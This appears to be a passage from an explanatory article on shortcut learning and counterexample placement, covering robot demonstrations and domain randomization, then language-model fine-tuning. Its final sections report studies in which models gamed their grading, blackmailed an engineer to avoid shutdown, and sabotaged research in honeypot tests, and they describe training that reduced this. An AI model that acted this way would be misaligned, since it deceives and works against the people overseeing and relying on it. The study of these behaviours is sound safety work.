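Tang and colleagues found a similar effect with more data. They trained a robot to pick up five kinds of object using 2,400 demonstrations, all filmed from a single fixed camera. When they tested it with a moving camera, it succeeded 43% of the time. When they replaced half of the demonstrations with pen demonstrations filmed from many viewpoints, success on the original objects rose to 83%. Designers may therefore not need to film every object from every angle.

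Camera movement helped, but too much of it lowered the success rate. In the pen task, training only on demonstrations with a moving camera gave a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 80.5% for many fixed positions. The best mixture, with one moving-camera demonstration for every three fixed ones, reached 89%. Tang and colleagues think the constantly changing images made the task harder to learn.

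### Where to put 200 counterexamples

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a bowl. In ordinary demonstrations the bowl is always on a mat, and the designer suspects that the robot is learning to reach for the mat. The budget covers 10,000 demonstrations. The bowl will be off the mat in 200 of them, so α is 2%.

Each scene also has 20 features that are irrelevant to the goal, such as the tablecloth, the lamp and a poster on the wall. Each feature has a usual value, which occurs in 90% of ordinary scenes, and an unusual one. If the features vary independently, an ordinary scene has on average two features with unusual values. The designer could place the counterexamples in three ways.

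The designer records 100 counterexamples in each of two fixed scenes. If each scene has two unusual features, only about 15 of the 9,800 ordinary demonstrations will match it exactly. When the robot recognizes either scene, there is then an 87% chance that the demonstration is a counterexample. The robot can reproduce every demonstration by looking for the bowl in these two scenes and reaching for the mat in all others.

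The designer builds a new scene for each of the 200 counterexamples and sets every feature by a coin toss. No feature is the same in all 200 scenes, but the scenes have ten unusual features on average, compared with two in the ordinary demonstrations. About 188 of the counterexamples have at least seven unusual features, as do about 23 of the ordinary demonstrations. The robot could therefore learn to look for the bowl only when a scene has many unusual features. It couldn't tell this from any single feature, but a network can quite easily add up weak evidence from many.

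The designer picks 200 of the 10,000 planned demonstrations at random and changes only the position of the bowl. Like the other scenes, these have two unusual features on average, and probably at most one of them has seven or more. Any difference in scenery between these demonstrations and the rest is due to chance.

| Placement | Cue left in the scenery | Counterexamples with the cue | Ordinary demonstrations with the cue | Information about D, out of 0.14 bits |
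|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed scenes | Looks like one of the two scenes | 200 of 200 | About 29 of 9,800 | 0.13 |
| 200 random scenes | At least seven unusual features | About 188 of 200 | About 23 of 9,800 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary scenes, bowl moved | None, apart from chance differences | – | – | 0 |

The last column covers all 20 features together. The 200 random scenes would be harder for the robot to memorize than the two fixed ones, but they are no better by this measure because the designer randomized only the counterexamples. If the other 9,800 scenes were just as random, the robot could no longer recognize the counterexamples by their strangeness, and this placement would be as good as moving the bowl in ordinary scenes.

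Even moving only the bowl leaves some cues outside the 20 features. The mat is empty in every counterexample, so the robot could learn to go to the mat whenever something is on it. That rule fails when the bowl is elsewhere and a cup is on the mat. To rule it out, the designer can leave other objects on the mat in some counterexamples.

The time of recording can also become a cue. In one Open X-Embodiment collection, Xing and colleagues found that the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and that the tasks happened to change at the same times. If the designer records all 200 counterexamples on the last afternoon, the daylight might distinguish them from the other demonstrations. It is safer to move the bowl in randomly chosen demonstrations throughout the recording period, on average one in 50.

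Designers can create counterexamples by editing existing images instead of recording new ones, but the edits may leave traces. Xing and colleagues took images of a banana and a watermelon, each recorded with only one camera and one background, and pasted each object into the other's scenes. The shortcut score fell in simulation and on a real arm, but not to zero. If only the counterexamples contain pasted objects, a network might learn to detect the pasting. The designer can prevent this cue from being useful by editing ordinary images in the same way, for example by cutting out an object and pasting it back in the same place.

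If the robot takes instructions, the designer can keep the image and change only the instruction and the action. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with existing recordings in *CAST*. A vision-language model suggested other things the robot could have done at a given moment, and a simpler policy generated the movements. The same image then appeared in training with several instructions, each calling for a different action, so the image alone couldn't determine the action.

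Human judges considered only about 70% of the new labels correct, but training on them roughly doubled a real arm's success rate on tasks with distracting objects on the table. Without those objects, the new training made little difference, presumably because the scene allowed only one sensible task, so the robot didn't need the instruction.

### When there are too many combinations to record

*Full crossing* means recording every combination of feature values. N features with k values each have k^N combinations, so five features with ten values each would need 100,000. *Partial crossing* covers every value but only some of the combinations, and relies on the policy to handle the rest. It can take as few as about kN changes to the scene, or 50 in this example.

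Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several such plans, using the same number of demonstrations for each:

- **Diagonal** changes every feature at once and never reuses a value.
- **L** starts from a base scene and changes one feature at a time, always returning the others to their base values.
- **Stair** also changes one feature at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so the scene drifts steadily away from where it started.

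In simulation with two features of ten values each, all three plans performed nearly as well with 20 changes as full crossing did with 100. With five features, only Stair clearly outperformed choosing combinations at random.

They then had a real robot arm put a fork in a container, varying five features with four values each. After training on 160 demonstrations from the L plan and a large existing robot dataset, it succeeded in 59 of 90 tests that combined two changes it had been trained on only separately. Without the existing dataset, it succeeded in 28. A policy trained on the existing dataset and 160 demonstrations of only the base scene succeeded in 22. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 tests, the L policy in 24, and the base-scene policy in 1.

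The Diagonal plan is puzzling because it pairs each value of one feature with a single value of the other. MiniVLA's ten viewpoints had the same structure, and MiniVLA's success rate fell to zero. The two studies used different policies and tasks, and Gao and colleagues mostly varied features other than the camera. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so relying on a Diagonal plan would be risky.

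Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, give a condition under which partial crossing is enough. Suppose a network represents each image as a sum of one vector for its shape and another for its colour. If it has seen a red circle, a red square and a blue square, it can work out the blue circle, because

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

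They prove that with representations of this kind, two combinations per value are enough to generalize perfectly to all the others. But networks trained from scratch developed such representations only when the training data already had many values and combinations, and large pretrained image models had them only in part. Two combinations per value is therefore a minimum, and may not be enough in practice.

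Partial crossing is also risky when one of the features breaks the proxy. In an L plan, the bowl leaves the mat only in the base scene. Every counterexample then has the base tablecloth, lamp and poster, so the robot can learn to look for the bowl only in that scene. A Stair plan is better because it keeps each new bowl position while changing the other features one by one, but it still covers only a few scenes for each position.

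The designer can avoid this by treating the bowl separately from the scenery. Fully crossing the bowl's position with the scenes already in the plan takes far less work than fully crossing the scenery features with one another, because someone only has to move the bowl. Suppose the plan has 50 scenes, chosen by partial crossing, with 200 demonstrations in each. If four of the 200 in every scene have the bowl off the mat, the total is again 200 counterexamples in 10,000 demonstrations. Since α is exactly 2% in every scene, no scenery feature or combination of features carries any information about D.

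Four counterexamples per scene can cover only a few bowl positions, so the positions should also differ from scene to scene. Physical features need more coverage than visual ones. In Gao and colleagues' real-robot tests, the robot succeeded in only 2 of 9 new combinations of fork position and table height, probably because they required grasps it had never made. It did better on combinations where at least one of the two features was purely visual.

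Filming with several cameras is another inexpensive way to cross features. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recorded each real demonstration with three cameras and moved one of them before the next demonstration. A counterexample recorded this way appears from three viewpoints, and each viewpoint appears in more than one demonstration. They also found that policies often inferred the camera's position from the fixed table and floor, a cue that varying the camera alone doesn't remove.

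A designer with a fixed budget also has to choose which features to vary at all. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) train policies on different amounts of data for each feature, then extrapolate to predict where more demonstrations would help most. In five simulated tasks, adding 100 demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when the demonstrations were divided equally among the features.

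This method finds the features that limit the robot's skill, which may not be the features a gate would use. In their real-world experiments, Zha and colleagues stopped varying the background because it had a negligible effect on performance. But a gate could still use the background if all the counterexamples share the same one.

### The same number of counterexamples, spread differently

No published experiment seems to hold the number of counterexamples fixed and vary only how widely they are spread over contexts. Several come close.

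Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained image classifiers to recognize both an object and the angle it was seen from. One dataset paired five car models with five ranges of angles, for 25 combinations. They increased the number of combinations in the training data while keeping the number of images constant. The classifiers became much better at combinations absent from training and somewhat worse at those included in it. But every combination in the training data was equally common, so the data had no large majority of ordinary examples in which a proxy worked.

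Zhou and colleagues tested a method for identifying invariant features on synthetic data, changing one property of the data at a time. Increasing the difference between environments raised the method's accuracy from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many examples also helped, but the gains shrank once the environments were diverse. This again supports spreading the data out, but the experiment didn't involve rare counterexamples or a policy that acts.

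Evidence from robots is harder to interpret because the amount of data often changes too. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that using several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made a negligible difference with about 16. But policies trained with more objects also had more demonstrations, because the study used all the demonstrations for each added object. Xing and colleagues' third object also added both new demonstrations and a new link between the cameras.

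The comparison proposed earlier for CoinRun would also work with the bowl, with the same 200 counterexamples spread over 2, 10, 50 or 200 scenes. The tests would put the bowl off the mat in scenes where training had always kept it on. If spreading matters as much as the calculations suggest, policies trained with counterexamples from two scenes should often reach for the empty mat, while those trained with counterexamples from 200 ordinary scenes should rarely do so.

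## When the agent can infer which environment it is in

A single frame of CoinRun doesn't show how strong gravity is. If the designer randomizes gravity in each episode, an agent that acts only on the current frame can't adjust to it, but an agent with memory can infer it from how high a recent jump went.

Memory complicates the case for broad randomization. Drawing features independently should stop an agent from recognizing counterexamples, but an agent with memory can use cues that appear only after a few seconds of interaction. A designer who checks only screenshots will miss these cues.

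Memory is often too useful to give up, though. The robot hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues reached its median of 13 targets with a policy that used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Two versions whose policy had no memory reached medians of 3.5 and 3. For the puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues, randomization made a memoryless policy more robust, but the policy still couldn't do the task consistently.

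### Automatic domain randomization

Researchers at OpenAI then tried to make the range of environments as wide as the agent could handle. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which sets the randomization ranges during training instead of leaving them to the designer.

Each parameter i, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range from φᵢᴸ to φᵢᴴ. ADR draws its value uniformly from that range, independently of the other parameters, so the overall distribution factorizes into one uniform distribution per parameter. At the start, both ends of every range equal a value calibrated on the real hand, and the policy trains in a single environment. ADR then repeats these steps:

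1. Draw a value for every parameter from its current range.
2. Pick one parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its range, with equal probability. This is called *boundary sampling*.
3. Run the policy in this environment and record how many targets it reaches, in a list for that end of that range.
4. Once the list is long enough, average it. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move that end inwards. Then clear the list.

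Between these tests, the policy trains in environments where every parameter varies freely within its range. It also trains on the test episodes.

To measure how wide the ranges have become, Akkaya and colleagues use the distribution's entropy divided by the number of parameters d:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ).

H is measured in *nats per dimension*. A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising H by 0.69 doubles the geometric mean of the range widths.

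ADR is a poor way to set the range of a goal's position. Suppose it starts with the coin at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level and gradually allows positions further left. Once the agent starts running past coins at the left boundary, its average score drops and ADR moves the boundary back, which removes the levels that penalize "go right". The agent might learn to seek the coin from the boundary episodes before the boundary moves back, but it is safer to set the full range of coin positions by hand and use ADR only to widen the range of physics. Regret-based selection tends to do the opposite, since it favours levels where the agent does worse than it could.

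### Results on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block task, again with ten trials per policy on the real hand, each capped at 50 targets.

| Policy | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Mean targets in a row | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | At most −0.348 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
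| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large version of ADR, since both policies trained for almost 14 days with the same settings. ADR's ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide, and outside simulation its policy reached about five times as many targets. In simulation, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better, so anyone choosing by simulated results would have picked the wrong policy.

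However, the researchers had tuned the hand-set ranges for the 2018 robot and simulator, and both had changed since. The original 2018 policy now averaged 4 targets, down from 18.8. The comparison therefore shows that ADR saves retuning, but it is weaker evidence about how ADR would do against freshly tuned ranges.

The ADR rows also don't isolate the effect of width. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from one run, so the ones with wider ranges had also trained for longer. In a separate test, the researchers trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had reached. The wider the ranges, the more slowly these policies learned, and all of them learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges ADR widened gradually.

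The Rubik's cube task required 43 successful moves to apply a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. After two weeks of training, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 moves and the ADR policy 3.8. The best policy trained for months, in a project that used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total. This policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed the scramble in two of ten trials, using a cube with built-in sensors. An earlier long-running policy had averaged 17.8 moves with ranges only about 1% narrower, so something other than the width of the ranges, such as longer training or chance, must explain the difference between these two.

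### What the hand learned during an episode

Akkaya and colleagues believe that ADR works because it produces *emergent meta-learning*, in which, without explicit instruction, the network learns how to learn about its current environment. They use the term only for learning about the environment's dynamics, meaning how it responds to actions.

To test this, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. The averages include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest environments would have dropped out of the averages early, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

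The researchers then disrupted the trials after the 10th and 30th flips. Erasing the network's memory made the next flip slower, although nothing in the environment had changed, and the hand then sped up again. Randomizing the physics again while leaving the memory intact also slowed the hand and made it drop the cube more often, probably because it was still acting on its estimate of the old physics. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never did quite as well as one that had started the trial with a broken joint. Its memory may have become too fixed on a working hand to adjust fully, or the hand may have needed more time.

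The researchers also trained small separate networks (probes) to read the physics from the LSTM's state. At the start of an episode, the probes could only guess whether a parameter was above or below its average. Within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass. The LSTM seems to keep mainly what the policy needs. A finer probe, which divided cube size into eight equal ranges, gained about 0.9 of a possible 3 bits of information in under five seconds and then roughly levelled off.

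Policies trained with wider ranges stored more of this information. The probe's accuracy on cube size rose from 68% for the small ADR policy to 83% for the XL one. Width and training time increased together here too, so either could explain the rise.

### Unfamiliar cars and unfamiliar bodies

More recent systems are designed to infer an environment's properties, rather than leaving that ability to emerge on its own. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They held out the most unusual 20% of about 500 cars from training.

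SPARC trains two policies together. The "expert" receives the car's true properties, such as its mass and wheel size, and compresses them into a short list of numbers. The "adapter" predicts those numbers from its last 50 observations and actions, and only the adapter races after training. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the expert first and the adapter afterwards. This table shows the percentage of held-out cars that each policy drove for a complete lap, averaged over three training runs.

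| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and recent history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Observation and true car properties | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

SPARC did best overall among the policies that weren't told the car's properties, but memory made much less difference here than for the robot hand. On the dirt track, the memoryless agent completed every lap and was slightly faster than SPARC. Its observations may already contain most of what it needs to drive an unfamiliar car.

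Giving the policy the car's true properties often made it perform worse on held-out cars, whose unusual properties it had never learned to use. After a game update changed the physics, this policy failed to finish with around 10% of the held-out cars, compared with under 5% for SPARC. The car's properties didn't reflect the change in physics, but SPARC could detect the effects in its recent history.

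*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) took randomization much further by training one walking policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory covers up to about 18 seconds and can include earlier attempts. On simulations of ten real robots absent from training, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a target, or 0.98 with five seconds to adapt first. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99. An older kind of memory network with the same training scored only 0.37, so memory alone isn't enough.

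The policy also coped with damage to real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it started stepping, then went back to rolling once they unlocked them. The network's average activity for four different humanoid bodies started out similar but separated into distinct clusters within five seconds. The network had evidently inferred which kind of body it was controlling.

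### Does limited capacity force a network to adapt?

Akkaya and colleagues suggest that wide ranges lead to adaptation because a network has finite capacity. If the distribution of environments is wide enough, the network can't memorize a special solution for each one, so it has to learn a general procedure for adapting.

The experiments show that the hand adapts, and that policies trained with more varied physics keep more information about the physics. But they don't show that limited network capacity causes the adaptation. Testing that would require training networks of different sizes on the same ranges of physics and checking whether larger ones need more variety before they start to adapt.

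Research on small Transformers has since tested the idea more directly, using prediction tasks instead of robots. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave a network items with arbitrary labels. It could memorize every label or learn to look the label up in the examples it had just received. It memorized the labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to use the examples when there were far more. The switch happened because memorizing more items takes longer, not because the network lacked capacity. With enough items, it learned the general method first.

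Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on sequences from K random processes, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. A network could estimate these probabilities from the current sequence, which also works for new processes, or recognize which of the K processes it was seeing and retrieve the probabilities it had memorized. They found that both explanations of a network's predictions can be right.

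With fewer than about 94 processes, the networks went straight to memorizing. Learning speed determined this threshold, since slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled it. Between 94 and about 7,000 processes, the networks first learned the general method but switched to memorization if trained long enough. The upper threshold is an extrapolation, but it seems to reflect capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that retrieves answers lowered this threshold tenfold.

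If this carries over to agents, they can easily memorize a few dozen fixed environments, and longer training can make things worse even with several thousand. That is another reason to draw a new environment for every episode.

But preventing memorization doesn't prevent a gate, because a gate only has to detect whether the current environment is a counterexample, not store a separate solution for each one. With α at 2%, that yes-or-no answer carries 0.14 bits of information on average. In five seconds, the robot hand picked up more than six times as much information about the size of its cube.

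### Adapting the method or switching the goal

An agent can use what it infers about its environment in two ways. One is *adaptation*, where the agent changes how it pursues its goal. For example, it might discover that gravity is strong and take off closer to the edge of a gap. The other is *gating*, where the agent changes which goal it pursues, as in the earlier example of running right only when gravity is strong.

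Designers want agents to adapt because a single fixed way of acting is a compromise between environments. The robot that switched between rolling and stepping changed its movements completely but still followed the same commands. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) treats domain randomization as a special form of meta-learning in which the task stays the same while the environment varies.

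Nothing in the network enforces this separation. The policy π(a | o, z) chooses an action a based on the observation o and what the agent has inferred about its environment, z. So z can affect both how high the agent jumps and where it goes. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, z was a single vector. When they replaced it with a vector from a different process, the network made the predictions appropriate to that process.

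Some researchers deliberately train agents to infer their goal. In one test in *MATE* (2026), the agent must infer from its own experience which of ten tasks it faces, such as opening a window or closing a drawer. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one component to recognize tasks that differ in both their physics and their rewards. The intended goal changes from task to task, so this isn't gating, but it shows that an agent can use memory to select a goal as well as a way of reaching it.

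The designer may also want the agent's immediate target to change. In another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it. It should collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this by including times without monsters. Monsters affect how much reward a shield is worth, so they aren't a context cue. The designer therefore has to ask whether the inferred feature should change what the agent pursues.

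Agents that infer their task can also rely on the wrong evidence. In *offline meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from recordings of many tasks and then must identify a new task from a short sample. The recordings of each task often come from a different policy, so the agent can identify the task from the policy's style of movement. *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested agents on samples recorded by unrelated policies. Every method that had to infer the task without labels did worse, and on a simulated runner with varying target speeds, two earlier methods almost completely failed to identify the task.

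These agents treated an irrelevant feature of the data as evidence about their goal, which is close to what a gate does. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) calls this a spurious relationship and tries to remove it. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to keep the sample's information about rewards and physics while suppressing traces of the policy that recorded it.

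### When the physics gives counterexamples away

A gate can use the physics only if the counterexamples' physics is recognizably different from that of other levels, and a designer could easily create such a difference by accident. Suppose the designer samples gravity uniformly from 6 to 14 m/s² in ordinary levels, the range in the Rubik's cube experiments, but leaves it at the level editor's default of 9.8 in every hand-built counterexample. The counterexamples make up 2% of training and look just like the other levels.

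If the agent can tell whether gravity is within 0.4 of the default, it can identify a group of levels that contains every counterexample and 10% of the ordinary levels. It can seek the coin in that group and run right in the other levels, which make up 88% of training, without losing any reward. If the counterexamples also use the default friction and control delay, and the agent can measure these equally well, only one ordinary level in 1,000 matches on all three, and counterexamples make up 95% of the matching levels.

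Randomizing the physics of the ordinary levels created this problem. If those levels had also kept the default physics, the agent could not have used physics to tell the two kinds of level apart. As with scenery, the designer has to draw the physics for both kinds from the same distribution. Because ADR's ranges are independent, it does this automatically for any solvable counterexamples it generates.

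A memoryless agent can't use this gate unless its current observation contains some evidence of the physics. It can still use colours, layouts and anything else it can see. Memory only adds to the possible cues, but no published experiment seems to have compared how often agents with and without memory learn gates.

Timing also limits how well an agent can change its behavior based on which environment it infers it is in. An agent that runs right might pass a coin near the start before it has learned much about gravity. Counterexamples that require an early decision are therefore harder to recognize by their physics, although an agent could learn to make a quick test jump first.

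Memory that lasts across attempts creates a different problem. Suppose an agent gets ten attempts at each level and can remember whether it found the coin. It could run right on the first attempt and look for the coin only if that fails. This narrower proxy works without any signature and loses only a tenth of the reward in each counterexample. If training accepts policies within 1% of the best possible return, counterexamples would need to make up more than 10% of levels to rule out the proxy.

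The designer can look for physical signatures by extending the earlier classifier check from single frames to short recordings. Each recording shows the same sequence of random movements, made in one of the two kinds of level with the coin hidden. A classifier with memory should be unable to tell which kind of level a recording came from.

Another option is to have a memoryless component choose the target and an adaptive one handle the movement. In the Rubik's cube system, similarly, an ordinary computer program worked out the sequence of turns, and the network received each one as an instruction. The network's memory could help it turn the cube but could do little to change its goal, so those experiments tell us about adaptation and not about gating. Whether this separation would reduce gating is untested, and the memoryless component could still rely on visible cues.

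## The same choice in training language models

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example responses, and in reinforcement learning it writes its own and receives a reward for each. Both methods can cover only a small sample of the situations the model will later encounter, so developers must again choose between a few targeted corrections and broad variety.

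The model reads the whole prompt before it answers, and many parts of it can serve as context cues, including the topic, the layout, the definitions of any tools the model can use, and the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Such cues are easier to detect than, say, the strength of gravity in a platform game. Developers also tend to assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, each with its own purpose and format, so a format often goes with one behaviour throughout training.

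### A question format that triggers a denial

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced several errors to accidental pairings of this kind. They studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all of its training data. In about 250 of the roughly 940,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, the user asks when somebody invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrects the mistake. The trained model also "corrects" questions that contain no mistake. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it can reply that he didn't.

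"Deny the invention" is a proxy for "deny the invention if the claim is false", and it fits all 250 examples. The rest of the dataset presumably contains plenty of questions with straightforward answers, which rule out denying everything. But those questions look different, so a model can fit all the data by denying the premise whenever a question has this form. The problem arose even though the 250 examples make up only about 0.03% of the data. The share of counterexamples among questions of the same form is what matters here, and it was apparently close to zero.

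Murray and colleagues then trained models with different numbers of false and true inventions. Removing false inventions and adding true ones with correct answers each reduced the wrong denials. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. The added examples are targeted counterexamples with the same format as the examples that caused the problem, so the model can no longer use the format to tell whether an invention is false.

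The 250 examples came from a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole set made wrong denials less common overall, so the question format wasn't the only cause.

Other cues in the same data had nothing to do with meaning. One dataset of mathematics problems used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses used an algebra library that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to test problems without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more often. It sometimes made up the library's output, and its accuracy fell. The behaviour persisted despite reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which rewards correct answers. An automated search by the same researchers found similar misplaced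 behaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Well behaved in chats, less so with tools

For safety, a more important format difference is between chats and *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools such as email to pursue a goal with little supervision. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in the grading of their work during reinforcement learning, and had also started to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

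This looks a lot like a gate, because nearly all the safety training's counterexamples to the bad behaviour were chats, and the behaviour stopped in chats. A less worrying explanation is that the model had no practice at behaving well with tools, and hadn't learned a rule that depends on whether they are present. Both explanations predict the same test results and have the same remedy, which is to include tools in the safety training.

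Anthropic had the same problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

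One of their tests supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so it is a context cue. But the name didn't fully control the behaviour, because the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

To test whether more varied training would help, Kutasov and colleagues changed some of their reinforcement-learning environments. The original prompts covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. They kept the requests, wrote longer and more varied system prompts, and added definitions of tools that were never useful for answering. Every conversation still had a human user, so the new environments were not very similar to the agentic tests. Yet models trained on a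 mixture of old and new environments improved on those tests noticeably faster than those trained only on the old environments.

The experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* that comes closest to broad randomization adds useless tools to safety prompts. If tool definitions appear in coding tasks but hardly ever in safety training, their presence distinguishes the two kinds of example. Adding them to safety prompts makes them a less reliable sign of which kind it is, much as adding empty ledges to ordinary CoinRun levels stops a ledge from marking the counterexamples.

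The effect was small, however, and the tools may not account for all of it. The system prompts changed at the same time, and some of the new ones were meant to describe circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, which made the examples harder as well as more varied.

### Training close to the test or far from it

Anthropic's first attempt at a repair was much more targeted. The tests were *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Anthropic used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similarly structured scenarios, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option, totalling about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The average rate of misaligned behaviour across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone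 for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

That is a surprisingly small effect for training so similar to the test. The AI in those transcripts did the right thing but often didn't discuss why. So the researchers generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%. Training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

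The researchers also built a dataset that looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and asks the AI for advice. The AI has no goal of its own to protect and no action to take. Training on three million tokens of this "difficult advice" worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios designed to resemble them.

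| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only (30M tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses (30M) | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses (85M) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice (3M) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

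The datasets differed more clearly in an automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour and which neither dataset targeted. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots didn't reduce misalignment in the audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's production models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on honeypot-like scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

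One would expect a model that had learned a narrower proxy, such as "behave well in stories where an AI could sabotage a rival", to score well on honeypots without doing better on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because developers lose a test that would have revealed a problem, while most of the problem may still be there.

### Better responses or more variety?

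The last row of the table shows that being unlike the test is not enough to make a dataset work. To make the advice data, Claude drafted and revised each prompt, then wrote a response with an added instruction to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Claude was then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without this rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training.

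Response quality and distance from the test are hard to separate in these results. Added instructions improved the responses to the honeypot-like scenarios, but the published description doesn't mention a final rewrite. Before any final rewrite, the honeypot-like data did better on the honeypots than the advice data (3% against 19%), though it was also about ten times as large. The missing experiment is to rewrite the responses to the honeypot-like scenarios in the same way and run the audit again. If the audit score then matched that of the advice data, the responses would explain the difference. If it didn't, we would have much more reason to believe that the scenarios themselves were too narrow.

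The advice data is very different from the test, but it isn't very varied, since all of it has the same format, in which a user describes a problem and the AI advises. So although the similar scenarios are a good example of targeted counterexamples, the advice data isn't quite an example of broad randomization.

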